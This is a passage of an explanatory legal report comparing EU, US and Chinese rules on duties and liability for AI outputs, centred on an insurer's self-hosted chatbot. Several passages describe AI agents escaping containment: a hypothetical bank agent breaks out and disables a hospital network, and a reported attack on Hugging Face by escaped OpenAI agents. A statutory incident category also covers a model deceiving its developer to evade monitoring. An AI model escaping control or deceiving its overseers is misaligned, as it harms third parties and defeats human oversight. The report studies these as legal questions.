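The last row is awkward in practice because the developer doesn't know this insurer exists. The insurer can ask for an agreement, but the Act doesn't specify what happens if a developer on another continent never replies.

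Before using the system, the insurer must assess its impact on applicants' fundamental rights under Article 27. The amendments let it refer to parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them. The insurer can also use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check the system for bias if other data would not be enough. Among other conditions, the amended Act requires that no other party receive or access this data, which is easier to ensure on the insurer's own machines than with a model behind someone else's API. As a financial institution, the insurer can satisfy part of its monitoring duty by following existing rules on internal governance.

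Suppose the model misreads a doctor's letter and suggests doubling a healthy applicant's premium. Someone with the authority to overrule the model must be overseeing it. The insurer must keep logs, must have told the applicant about the AI, and may have to explain its role in the decision. The policyholder with chest pain has none of these protections against wrong advice if the chatbot is not high-risk, even though the insurer uses the same model for both.

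### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for products. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

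| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure and marking (Article 50) |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on intimate images without consent and child abuse material; marking for older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III, including Articles 25, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices |
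| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 25 is in the postponed chapter, so neither the recruiting company nor the insurer can yet rely on it to demand a supplier's help.

The high-risk rules also don't apply to systems put into service before the relevant date unless the company later makes significant design changes. An insurer that launched its pricing system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years outside these rules. Self-hosting makes this easier, because the insurer can keep the same weights indefinitely, whereas an API customer has to switch models when the developer retires one.

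National authorities will supervise most deploying firms. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises providers when the same corporate group made both the general-purpose model and the system. It would therefore normally supervise OpenAI for ChatGPT, but it doesn't supervise an unrelated company that uses ChatGPT.

### Cloud intermediaries, agents and unclear purposes

Daniel Schnurr, an information systems professor, wrote both of CERRE's papers on these rules in June 2026, before the amendments became law. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are corporate members of CERRE, supported or gave input to the series. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. Some of the proposals would still suit them, particularly Microsoft, which supplies models and AI systems to firms that will have to ask for help under Article 25.

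Firms that build on a model often get it through a cloud provider. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that such a firm may have a contract with the cloud provider but none with the model's developer. Article 25(4) seems to call for a separate agreement with each supplier, but a firm can't make an agreement with a company it can't identify. Schnurr proposes instead that the firm ask the cloud provider for information, and that the cloud provider ask the developer. This is more practical, but the Act largely doesn't specify what the developer owes the cloud provider, so the arrangement depends on the contract between them.

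Schnurr also wants to limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm about the high-risk system itself, and to let suppliers exclude such uses in their terms. Article 25(4), unlike paragraph 2, contains no opt-out. Under his proposal, a supplier would still have the duty if it had a contract concerning that system and knew and accepted the use, for instance because it had marketed its product for that purpose. For downloaded weights, the proposal would nearly undo lawmakers' deliberate choice to keep open-source general-purpose models inside the duty, because a developer that only publishes weights has no contract about anyone's recruiting tool or pricing system.

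AI agents widen the gaps. An agent may call a search engine or another company's software, and the operator of that service may never learn that it contributed to a high-risk decision, so a written agreement in advance is hardly possible. These services are often free to use but seldom open-source, so the exemption for open-source tools rarely applies. Agents can also drift into high-risk uses. If an employee asks an agent to "sort out the vacancies in the Munich office", it might start ranking applicants although nobody intended it for recruitment. CERRE asks whether the agent's provider or the company running it should be responsible, and finds that Article 25 doesn't fit the case well. Under the current wording, it would be hard to hold either to the high-risk rules, because the obligations of both depend on an intended purpose.

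Problems can also arise between systems that each work properly. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, one of which scores patients' risk before surgery. Its vendor retrains it within planned limits, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But a second system uses those scores to decide when to alert nurses after an operation, and nobody tested that system with the new scores. Its alerts could get worse even though it hasn't changed. CERRE also notes that the Act does not appear to directly require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

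### The promised guidelines

The European Commission has promised to clarify some of this. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists eleven sets of guidance for 2026, including one on value-chain responsibilities and another on substantial modification. The July amendments also require the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 25 and 26, but set no deadline. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published even a draft of the value-chain guidelines.

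A company that wants a high-risk system ready by December 2027 will choose its model and sign with its suppliers some time before then. Because of the delay, Article 25 doesn't yet entitle it to test results, known failure modes or notice of updates, so it would be wise to ask for them in those contracts now. The insurer could do this with its guard-model vendor and cloud provider, but not with the model's developer.

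## How do the United States and China place the duty?

The United States has no general federal law on what an AI model may write. Three states put duties on the companies that train the largest models, and other state laws apply to whoever offers a particular kind of service, such as a companion chatbot. In China, a firm that offers generative AI to the public is responsible for its content, regardless of who trained the model.

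### State laws on frontier developers

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. From 2028, Illinois will require them to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

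California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition.

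Few models exceed the threshold, though analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about 3% of the threshold. Better training methods also let developers build stronger models with the same computation, so a very capable model can stay below the threshold. A firm that downloads an open-weight model today is therefore probably using one that none of the three laws covers.

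### Whether the duties follow a model onto a customer's servers

The developer of a model above the threshold keeps its duties when the model runs on a customer's infrastructure. Under California's definition, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, copy or change the model, or build it into other software. Installing a closed model in a bank's data centre and publishing a model's weights both count as deployment. The developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments.

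The duties that continue afterwards concern the developer's own conduct. A large developer must review its framework every year, comply with it, and make no misleading statements about it. The law doesn't require any developer to monitor customers' copies or to be able to withdraw them. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in an emergency. The final list of what the transparency report must contain omits this disclosure.

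The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no such limit, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). If a bank runs a frontier model on its own machines in Manhattan, the model is operating in New York even if the developer has no office there.

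The developer, not the bank, still owes the duties. One clause is unclear because it sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a large frontier model in New York without the required disclosure statement. But the section requires that statement only from large frontier developers, so the penalty probably doesn't apply to customers.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to change this. California's definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and a firm that adds a little training to a downloaded model hasn't used that many itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is less explicit about whose computation counts, but a court would probably read it the same way.

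### Reporting an incident on a customer's server

The California, New York and Illinois laws all require the developer to report any "critical safety incident" related to its frontier models, with no exception for copies that someone else runs. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

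There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

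Suppose a bank runs a frontier model as an agent on its own premises. The agent escapes its restricted environment and disables a hospital's network, and a patient dies. This looks like a loss of control, so the developer must report the incident once it finds out, but these laws don't require the bank to tell the developer or the state. A bank employee may use the reporting channel that each state must open to the public, but the whistleblower protections cover only the developer's staff.

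A developer that learns less about its customers has less to report, which is a poor incentive. A contract can correct this by requiring the customer to report incidents to the developer, and a customer buying a closed model to run on its own premises should expect such a clause.

The deception category fits self-hosting especially badly because it concerns the developer's controls and monitoring. If the developer has neither on the customer's machines, the model cannot subvert them, and deceiving the bank's own monitors seems to fall outside the wording. The incident categories also exclude most near misses. Late changes to the California bill limited some categories to events that cause actual harm, according to another California Assembly analysis.

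When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote in her signing memo that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces the memo in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The bill that amended the act lacks the memo's sentence about modified models but preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

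Each state's attorney general enforces its law. In California, penalties go up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, they go up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The chest-pain answer would not be a critical safety incident in any of these states, even if the insurer had used a frontier model, because the chatbot gave a wrong answer and nobody lost control of it.

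### Laws on chatbots

State chatbot laws mostly bind the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. The operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, the operator must also report the number of referrals each year. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

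These are among the few American rules that require a company to moderate a chatbot's answers, and they apply wherever the model runs. If a start-up downloads an open-weight model and uses it to offer Californians a companion chatbot, the start-up is the operator, and the model's developer is not unless it offers a companion chatbot of its own.

The insurer's chatbot would probably fall outside both laws, because they exclude customer-service bots. Two narrower laws come closer to covering it. California forbids AI systems to imply that they hold a health-care licence. This rule binds both developers and deployers, so an insurer could not call its chatbot "Doctor Anna". Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Neither law sets a standard for the accuracy of answers about symptoms.

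### What remains of Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by automated systems, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

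The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. It still divides duties between developers and deployers. A developer must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, limitations and material updates, and explain how to monitor it. A deployer must tell people that it uses the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Both must keep records for three years.

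The division works when a firm buys a finished product. If an insurer in Denver buys a pricing tool, the vendor is the developer, and the insurer can demand its documents. If the insurer instead builds the tool on a downloaded model, it remains a deployer, with all the duties towards applicants. But it isn't a developer, because the law exempts firms that build a system for internal purposes and don't make it available to others for such decisions. The company that trained the model isn't a developer either, unless it designed or marketed the model for this kind of use. The law also exempts a company whose component ends up in such a system without its actual knowledge.

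So nobody has to document the self-hosted tool for the insurer. Applicants also get less information, because the insurer must pass on details such as the types of personal data used only to the extent that it has received them from a developer. The EU's Article 25(4) is at least meant to keep model developers involved in supplying information, although an insurer that asks for it may get no reply.

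The law also exempts chatbots that answer people's questions in natural language if nobody intends them for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using their output that way. The insurer could meet the second condition with one sentence in its terms of use.

According to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the law also lets courts hold developers and deployers liable for discrimination based on their relative fault, and it voids any indemnity that shields a party from liability for its own discrimination. A vendor therefore cannot shift the entire cost of a biased system to its customer by contract.

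### Federal law and pre-emption

Some federal laws apply to AI products as they do to other products, including the ban on deceptive business practices and the rules on medical devices. Since May 2026, a newer law, the Take It Down Act, has required platforms that host users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to the site where someone posts an image, not the computer that generated it.

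It is uncertain how long the state laws will last, because the White House and some members of Congress want federal law to override them. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reports that in 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove one such provision from a budget bill, and that the defence bill went ahead without another.

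President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. An executive order doesn't itself cancel a state's statute, so agencies have to win in court or rely on powers Congress has already given them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

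In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws on AI development. If the final text keeps that scope, it would affect the frontier laws most and might not affect chatbot laws or Colorado's rules for deployers. Self-hosting firms would then keep most of their present duties, while the model's developer would lose some. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

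The federal government used a more forceful kind of control in June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. It could do this because the models ran on machines it or its cloud partners operated. Like an EU recall, such an order would not reach weights that firms had already downloaded.

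### China's rule for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Article 9 makes these providers responsible as producers of online content. A chatbot's operator is therefore treated roughly like a publisher, and can't defend itself to a regulator by pointing out that another company trained the model.

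Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further) and report it to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the activity. Unlike the American frontier laws, Article 14 requires reports regardless of the number of deaths or the dollar amount of damage.

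A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 requires the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 and largely keeps the approach. Firms in Europe and the United States have no comparable official pass mark for a chatbot's filters.

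Many of the listed risks are political, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", so much of the required moderation is censorship. But the list also includes seriously inaccurate content in medical information services, so a Chinese insurer would have to test for answers like the one about chest pain. It is less clear that the insurer would have to report such an answer if one got through, since a medical mistake isn't necessarily illegal content.

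### Filing, registration and internal use

A Chinese insurer that downloads an open-weight model and offers a chatbot to policyholders is the service provider. China's generative AI measures define a provider as whoever uses the technology to offer the service, including through an API. A developer that only publishes weights probably doesn't meet that definition for products other companies build with them, although DeepSeek is a provider for its own app and API.

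Before launch, the insurer has to deal with one of two procedures, which English translations often confuse:

- Filing (备案) is the heavier one. The provider submits a security assessment, with details of its training data, blocked keywords and test questions, to the provincial internet regulator, which examines them and passes the case to the national Cyberspace Administration. The measures require it for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators read this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.
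- Registration (登记) is a lighter procedure with the provincial regulator, for applications that directly call a model that has already gone through filing.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing, and provincial regulators had registered 105 applications that year. Filing is formally a notification, but it works much like a licence because a firm that launches without filing risks an order to suspend the service.

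The regulator's notices on registration cover applications that call a filed model "through an API or other means", which could include an unmodified copy on the firm's own servers. A fine-tuned copy is less likely to qualify, because its answers are no longer those of the model the regulator examined. The insurer will probably need a full filing for a fine-tuned copy, though provincial offices may differ. Under the 2024 document, firms that build on another company's model also had to use one that had completed filing, which would rule out most foreign open-weight models. It is unclear whether regulators still insist on this.

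Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. An insurer could therefore give its claims staff an assistant built on any open-weight model without filing or registering it, though laws on personal data and cybersecurity would still apply. The measures don't define "the public". A chatbot open to every policyholder almost certainly counts as public, but a tool for a few partner clinics is harder to classify.

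| Question | EU | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must moderate outputs? | No general duty; developers of systemic-risk models for large-scale dangers, and makers of systems that could produce banned intimate images | No general duty; operators of companion chatbots in some states | Whoever offers the service to the public |
| Who must report an incident? | Developers of systemic-risk models; from December 2027, also providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers, for a few severe kinds of incident | The service provider, for illegal content and illegal use it discovers |
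| Does self-hosting change the answer? | Often: the firm usually becomes the provider of the system, while the developer remains the provider of the model | Little on paper: developers keep their duties but may never learn of an incident, and chatbot laws still bind the operator | Little for a public service, though a modified model may need a full filing; internal use is exempt |

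## Who pays when an output causes harm?

A fine under any of these laws goes to the state, so the policyholder who had a heart attack after the chatbot advised waiting until Monday has to claim compensation in a civil court. The two main routes are a product liability claim, which requires showing that a product was unsafe, and a negligence claim, which requires showing that somebody was careless. Carelessness is harder for an outsider to prove about software.

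### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Member states must write it into their own law by then. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

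Under the 1985 law, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, so it covers a self-hosted chatbot. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has it developed or puts their name on it, including a firm that builds something for its own use. The insurer is therefore a manufacturer. Being a statutory health fund probably won't exempt it, because under the directive's preamble, products made for publicly funded services count as commercial.

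If the insurer launched the chatbot in November 2026, the old law still covers it. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the change came through a software update or the system's own continued learning. A major retraining in 2027 could therefore bring the chatbot under the new rules.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. An insurer that retrains its own chatbot every few months clearly controls it. It is less clear whether the developer of a downloaded model does, because the developer can't install a fix on the servers where the model runs.

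### Is a wrong answer a defect?

The directive's preamble also states that information, such as media files and e-books, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law on a case about an Austrian newspaper. Its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

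The policyholder seems to have the better argument. The insurer's lawyers would probably compare the chatbot to that newspaper, but the comparison is weak because the newspaper printed the same text for everybody, while the chatbot generated its answer by running software on this policyholder's question. The preamble names AI systems as software, and states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. No court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

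The claim would be safer if it focused on the design. The insurer left the guard model without a category for urgent symptoms and didn't program the chatbot to give the emergency number when someone reports chest pain. Both are faults in the product, however the sentence itself is judged. A banner saying "this is not medical advice" wouldn't be enough, because under the directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

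### Suppliers of components

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective. A component can be intangible, so a guard model qualifies, and a chat model very probably does too. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek a share from the others.

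Suppose a court awards the policyholder €200,000 and finds both the insurer and the guard-model vendor liable. The policyholder can collect the full amount from the insurer, which may then ask the vendor for part of it. But if the vendor is a small company, the insurer may have waived that right in their contract. The directive allows such waivers for small software makers, although no contract can limit what the injured person receives.

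The vendor would also have a defence, because a component maker isn't liable if the defect lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions the manufacturer gave it. If the insurer ordered a filter for insults and self-harm, the vendor supplied what it was asked for. The vendor would be more likely to be liable if it had advertised the filter as suitable for health advice, since under the directive a safety device's failure to prevent the damage it is meant to prevent is evidence of a defect.

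Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. vLLM's volunteers are therefore probably not liable, and the insurer is liable for any defect in their program that harms a policyholder.

The exemption is much less certain to protect a company such as OpenAI or Alibaba when it publishes free weights. The directive treats free supply as commercial if it happens in the course of business, and these companies sell access to models or rent out computers to run them. The preamble also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, but most developers withhold their training data and much of their training code. A university that publishes a small model has a much stronger claim to the exemption.

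If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. They may be able to sue the representative that a foreign model developer appoints under the AI Act. If the developer is exempt from appointing one, the injured person might have nobody in Europe to sue except the insurer.

### Firms that fine-tune a model

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the AI Act's concept of substantial modification here, so that a firm that becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under product liability law.

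Injured people could fare badly if courts also used the Commission's compute test to decide whether fine-tuning is substantial, because almost no fine-tuning meets it. Under Hacker and Holweg's consequence scanning, fine-tuning with biased or risky data counts as substantial even when it uses little compute. The directive's fallback definition, for products without a threshold in safety law, doesn't mention compute either. Under that definition, a change is substantial if it was outside the original risk assessment and made the product more dangerous.

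The question matters to a consultancy that fine-tunes models and sells them to insurers, and to the original developer, which wants to show that someone else introduced the defect. It makes little difference to the insurer, which is the chatbot's manufacturer either way.

Hacker and Holweg would also use their side-by-side test of the original and modified models to divide liability. If only the modified model gives the harmful answer, the firm that modified it would be liable. If the original also gives it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer would be liable. Both may be liable if the fine-tuning made an existing fault worse.

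Suppose experts ask each version the chest-pain question 500 times, and 5 of the original's answers (1%) and 40 of the fine-tuned version's (8%) advise waiting. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. If fine-tuning raises the rate of bad answers from *r*₀ to *r*₁, and it added bad answers without preventing any, it caused (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ of the fine-tuned version's bad answers, or seven in eight here.

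The test is harder to apply to the remaining one in eight. With enough runs, nearly any model will give a bad answer at a measurable rate, so statistical significance doesn't settle whether the original was defective. A court would have to decide what rate is too high, and 1% seems far too high for a question about a possible heart attack.

To make such comparisons possible, Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference versions. They suggest a new law under which, if a developer hadn't deposited one, courts would presume fault or a defect until the developer showed otherwise.

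### Harm that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. An applicant who is overcharged because of a pricing model therefore can't claim under it, and neither can a customer who loses money because a chatbot misdescribed a refund.

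People with such losses have to rely on contract law, data protection law, equality law or national tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Tort claims usually require proof of fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, a decision Hacker and Holweg call potentially hasty. They expect individuals facing a long chain of suppliers to find the burden of proof onerous and sometimes impossible to meet.

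National courts can still hold companies liable for harmful outputs. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions its software had generated if it knew about them and didn't act. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to language models, requiring each company to take the steps that are possible and reasonable given its control over the system. They also expect courts to use the AI Act's requirements as a guide to reasonable care, even for systems that aren't high-risk. If they are right, the insurer can't defend itself by arguing that the Act requires little of an ordinary chatbot.

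### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American claimants usually claim both negligence and product liability. For negligence, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their injury. Much depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Product liability law varies by state but generally covers manufacturing flaws, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings.

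Courts have long hesitated to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product. People suing AI companies therefore tend to focus on the design of the app, such as missing age checks, more than on individual sentences in its output.

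Two decisions, one Canadian and one American, come closest to dividing responsibility between a deploying firm and its suppliers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint et al., *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about C$812, and the airline said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to disagree with it.

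The mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in October 2024, after his suicide. He had been using the company's Character.AI app. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had previously worked. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, and wasn't prepared at that stage to treat its output as protected speech.

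Google's position was like that of a model developer whose technology ends up in another company's chatbot. Under widely followed American rules, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in integrating it and this makes the product defective. The judge held that the mother had alleged enough for her claim to proceed on the theory that Google supplied a component, but she had not yet proved any of her allegations.

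The parties agreed to settle on 7 January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contain no admission of liability and don't disclose the terms. The companies also settled suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to the Associated Press (2026). The theory about component suppliers therefore never reached a trial or an appeal.

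This theory would be harder to use against the developer of the insurer's model, which took no part in building the chatbot. The claimant would have to show that the weights themselves were defective.

Suppliers that do more of a customer's work are more exposed to liability. In 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent and so could be directly liable for discrimination.

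### Cases still before the courts

The closest match to the insurer's case is a Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Both suits are in California state courts. A ruling in either could show how American judges treat a wrong medical answer, as opposed to an app that fosters dependence.

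In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a different case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Part of OpenAI's defence is that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

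States have started to sue as well, beginning with Florida, which sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks.

California then sued on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed safeguards for its experiments and missed signs of earlier escapes. The state bases its claims on unfair competition and public nuisance, so it doesn't have to prove that any individual was injured.

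California's suit against OpenAI seeks court orders to change how the company works, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The penalty alone might be small. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators, and if a court counted each as one violation by each of the two defendants, 80 of them would come to $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, for example by the number of people a statement misled. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

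None of these cases involves a model that the deploying firm downloaded and ran itself. In the American chatbot cases, the company that offers the service also operates the model, and in California's case OpenAI was running its own experiments. California's argument depends on OpenAI having had the means to contain and watch its agents. If a bank's self-hosted agent broke out in the same way, the bank would be the one with those means.

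### Should open-source AI be immune?

People who publish open-source software have rarely paid for the harm it does. Bryan Choi, a law professor, attributes this in *Tainted Source Code* (2025) to licence terms, ideological commitments in open-source communities, and practical obstacles such as anonymous contributors. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi proposed that the law focus less on AI systems and more on the people who build them.

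In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Choi argues that the open-source label shouldn't bring any special immunity. Choi compares the idea that it does to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine under which American courts refused to make charitable hospitals pay for negligence, partly because damages would drain money meant for good works. Most states abandoned the doctrine from the 1940s onward, since a careless nurse does the same harm in a charitable hospital as in any other. Choi accepts that donating a model may be generous and useful, but holds that the donor must still take due care.

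AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that open development would be discouraged by efforts in five states to write into law or expand developers' liability for what others do with their models. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) also advises against broad liability for downstream harms.

The strongest argument against making open-weight developers pay for all later harm is that they might well stop publishing, and everyone who uses open models safely would lose them. OpenAI can add the expected cost of lawsuits to the price of its API and correct a fault for all its customers on the same day. A developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise and no access to other people's copies.

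This is a good argument against making developers pay for harm regardless of fault. It is weaker against negligence liability, which covers only what the developer could reasonably have done, such as testing the model, describing its limits honestly and deciding whether to release it. The insurer's policyholder would probably lose a negligence claim against a careful developer even if the developer had no immunity. But if a developer's own tests had shown that the model told heart-attack patients to wait, and it recommended the model for medical use anyway, it is hard to see why offering the model as a free download should protect it.

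### What the indemnities cover

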